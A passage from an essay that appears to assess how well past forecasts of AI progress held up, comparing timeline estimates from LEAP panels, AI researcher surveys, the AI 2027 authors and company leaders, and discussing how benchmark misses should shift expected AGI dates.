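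His main conclusion is probably right, but his choice of questions exaggerates it. Several of the forecasts he scored were for 2030 or later, and these can be proved too slow long before they can be proved too fast. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten milestones a median date of 2030, and two of them have happened by the end of 2026. If we score only those two, she appears to have underestimated AI every time.

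Forecasts for a fixed date that has already passed don't have this problem. The best example is the AI Digest survey, where the errors on benchmarks were smaller and one of them overestimated AI progress. Todd also cites LEAP's forecast that people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. Forecasters also clearly underestimated AI on the 2022 tournament's benchmark questions, which had fixed dates. So fixed-date forecasts still show an underestimate, but it looks less extreme than a gap of 28 years.

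Todd's results also depend on the subjects he scored. Nearly all of the large misses he found concern mathematics, programming and revenue, where growth has been unusually fast. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. He does not score forecasts about robots, where several panels may have expected too much.

Todd's verdict on company leaders is the weakest part of his assessment. He scores the other groups by comparing numerical forecasts with outcomes, but he scores the leaders with a rule of thumb about delays. An event forecast for six months away that takes 18 has taken three times as long, which isn't obviously a small error. The result also depends on which of the leaders' many public statements he counts. For example, Amodei's forecast that AI would outdo almost everyone by 2026 or 2027 can't be fully scored until the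 end of 2027.

### How the forecasters behind *AI 2027* revised their dates

In the summer of 2025, some forecasters who had expected very fast progress concluded that they had been too optimistic. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought AI might reach a task time horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He calculated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress had sped up but without the very large jumps he had considered possible.

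Results also fell behind a curve published with the *AI 2027* scenario, which had AI completing four-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2025. The forum user tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, pointed out that GPT-5 managed only 25-minute tasks and called this strong evidence against the scenario's assumption that each doubling of task length would come faster than the last. tdko was right that no model would catch up with the curve that year. But after METR's result of 3.1 hours in May 2026, the recent trend suggested that AI would pass four hours by about June, six months later than the curve had predicted.

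When Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, its model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers. Eli Lifland distrusted the model and gave 2030 as his own median. The group had moved its dates somewhat later by early 2026, then moved them slightly earlier in the middle of the year. Todd also reports the group's own estimate that events have gone 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

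In 2026 the group also changed its method. It used to extend the trend in task time horizons to the length it thought would be enough to automate programming, but nobody knows what that length is. It now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers inside AI companies. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as the point when the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

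The simple version of the calculation uses three estimates Kokotajlo made in mid-2026: that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

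The forecast depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 times, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. From that start, the gain must double 8.9 times, which delays the automated coder by two years, to the spring of 2030. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at four times, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

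The group now says that all its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments. LEAP's forecasts are not based on that assumption, so the group's dates should be earlier even if the two agreed about the technology.

### What each group expects

The table compares each group's most recent forecasts. The event being forecast differs at least slightly from row to row, except where noted.

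| Group | Within about a year | Around 2030 | 2040 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (2025 and 2026) | 3.4-hour software tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 8-hour software tasks at 80% success: 50% by 2030. AI assists with 18% of American work hours | A majority of the panel agrees that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation: about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |
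| LEAP superforecasters (2026) | 3.5-hour tasks, measured the same way | 8-hour tasks: 50% by 2028 | The same agreement: about 40% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI): 10% by 2027 | No separate figure | HLMI: 50% by 2047. Every occupation fully automatable: 50% by 2116 |
| AI Digest respondents (around the end of 2024) | Benchmark scores for 2025 | Half of them expect HLMI, with the same wording, by 2030 | Nine in ten expect HLMI by 2040 |
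| Kokotajlo (2026) | No separate figure | Automated coder: spring 2028, on the simple calculation. AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks: 50% by 2030 | A one-in-ten chance that such AI takes more than 25 years |
| Company leaders | Amodei (January 2025): better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Legg (December 2025): AI does the cognitive tasks most people do, 50% by 2028, and matches exceptional human achievements three to six years later | No figure |
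| Company staff (July 2026) | Their employers believe they "could be close to" automating AI research, with no date | No figure | No figure |

The last row comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. According to a comment published with the statement, the leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

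Newspaper reports can make such views sound more definite than they are. Experts said in November that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'*. "As soon as" gives the early end of a range, so such a report is compatible with a median several years later. Kokotajlo's curve also began in 2027, but its median was 2030.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

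AI Digest respondents and the researchers in the 2023 survey forecast HLMI with the same wording, but the first group's date was 2030 and the second's was 2047. Part of the gap is due to the arrival of reasoning models between the two surveys. Some AI Digest respondents may also have ignored robots, since the AI Futures Project describes that question as covering only cognitive tasks. The dates were also calculated differently, with 2030 being the median of individual answers and 2047 coming from averaged probability curves.

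But the two groups surveyed were also very different. Of the AI Digest respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, while the median among the researchers was 5%. People who read a newsletter about rapid AI progress are more likely than most to expect rapid progress to continue.

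Critics have accused the researcher survey of the same fault. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that it may have leaned towards an alarmist view. This would presumably make its dates too early, since people who worry about AI often expect it soon. But the survey's own comparison of respondents with people who didn't reply pointed slightly the other way, and few respondents had thought much about HLMI before. AI Impacts says many such criticisms misunderstand the method, and attributes some of the misunderstandings to its own brief description of the 2022 edition. The researchers also expected AI's advances in mathematics much later than they came, which counts against the charge of alarmism.

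Surveys of attitudes don't show when researchers expect AGI. Most respondents to the survey that Sandle reported wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI, but a researcher could want that because she expects AGI in 2028 or because she dislikes what AI already does. The results also depend on the question. University College London polled 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, and only 9% said that AI had more risks than benefits (Tech Brew, 2025). Both results can be true, since people can think a technology is good on balance and still want it to arrive more slowly.

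Company leaders have the most direct financial interest. A belief that AGI is near helps them raise funds and recruit staff, and they lose little if the date slips by a year. Employees often own shares, so they have some of the same interest. The staff statement is a partial exception, because its signers asked for tools that could slow their own employers down. But describing a product as almost too powerful to control can be good publicity. Employees who think AGI is far off also had little reason to sign.

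Superforecasters have a different incentive, because they earned their reputations on questions where dramatic change was rare and giving it a low probability usually scored well. That habit would explain why they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal. But the habit isn't fixed, since LEAP's superforecasters were slightly more optimistic than its experts about task time horizons in 2026.

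None of these motives makes a forecast wrong. Amodei has an obvious interest in optimism, but anyone who ignored the leaders for that reason would have done worse on most of the questions Todd scored. It makes sense to discount their dates somewhat, as Todd does, and to give more weight to claims that outsiders can check.

### Why one-year and long-range forecasts differ

People who forecast a year ahead mostly start from the latest benchmark score and extend the trend, adjusting for anything unusual. The main choice is which stretch of the trend to use, and Cotra and Todd both got this wrong.

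The assumed doubling time matters much more over a longer period. A task time horizon of 40 hours at the end of 2026 would reach about 130 hours a year later if it doubled every seven months, and about 400 hours, three times as long, if it doubled every 3.6 months. After four years, the slower trend gives about 4,600 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work, while the faster one gives more than 400,000 hours, or about two centuries. Few forecasters would take the second figure literally, so they have to judge what might change the trend instead of just extrapolating it.

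To forecast AGI from longer task time horizons, forecasters need a definition of AGI and a view about abilities that METR's tasks don't cover, such as judgment and continual learning. They may also have to forecast chip supply, regulation and how employers will react. For LEAP's question, they must guess when half of a panel will agree that AGI has arrived. None of these has a trend they can extend, which explains why people who agree about next year can disagree by decades about AGI.

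In an example from Epoch AI, Lifland expected AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has publicly argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmark scores show. If Erdil thinks high scores are only weakly connected to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), he can forecast the same scores as Lifland for next year and still expect AGI much later.

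### How far should the misses move the date of AGI?

One view is that forecasters should move their AGI dates much earlier. Most based those dates at least partly on how fast they thought AI was improving, and it has improved faster. Someone who expected the best models to need until 2030 to solve a third of a set of hard programming problems misjudged progress by years, and presumably made the same mistake in forecasting AGI. The researchers' 2047 date looks especially doubtful, since their field expected a famous mathematical problem to remain unsolved until the 2050s.

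Another view is that short-range results should change forecasts of general AI very little. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the later group very slightly ahead. The accuracy of the benchmark forecasts would therefore support the later dates as well as it would support 2030, although the AI Futures Project remarks that a naive reader might take it as a sign that HLMI is on track for 2030. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to people's long-range forecasts of catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues had also found that researchers' dates for near milestones did not predict their dates for human-level AI.

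These findings show that we can't yet use short-range scores to identify the best long-range forecasters. They leave open whether forecasters should revise their dates. If a whole group underestimates the pace of progress, its most and least accurate members may both need to move their dates earlier.

A made-up example shows what the size of the change depends on. A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that present methods lead fairly directly to AGI, and a 60% chance that some obstacle that benchmarks don't measure stands in the way. She gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. Her overall chance is 0.4 × 80% plus 0.6 × 10%, or 38%.

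Then AI does far better on benchmarks than she expected. If she thinks such results were twice as likely without the obstacle as with it, her probability that there is no obstacle rises from 40% to 57%. Her chance of AGI by 2035 then rises from 38% to 50%, and her median may move by many years. But if she thinks scores would have risen just as fast either way, her forecast should stay at 38%.

The 2025 results gave her little reason to change her forecast, because people who predicted early and late dates had done equally well. The 2026 results are stronger evidence, particularly in mathematics, where AI solved open problems that many people had expected to require original ideas. It seems reasonable to move the early part of the curve a good deal, since very fast progress now looks more likely than it did. The late part should move less, because these results don't rule out a serious obstacle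 in memory, judgment or physical work.

Tests on real work can separate the two possibilities better than another benchmark can. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two best models on Epoch AI's index of AI capability, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Someone who believes in hidden obstacles would have predicted this, but someone who expects AGI by 2030 can answer that the models only need to pass such tests within the next few years. Repeating the test with each new generation would show whether they are getting closer.
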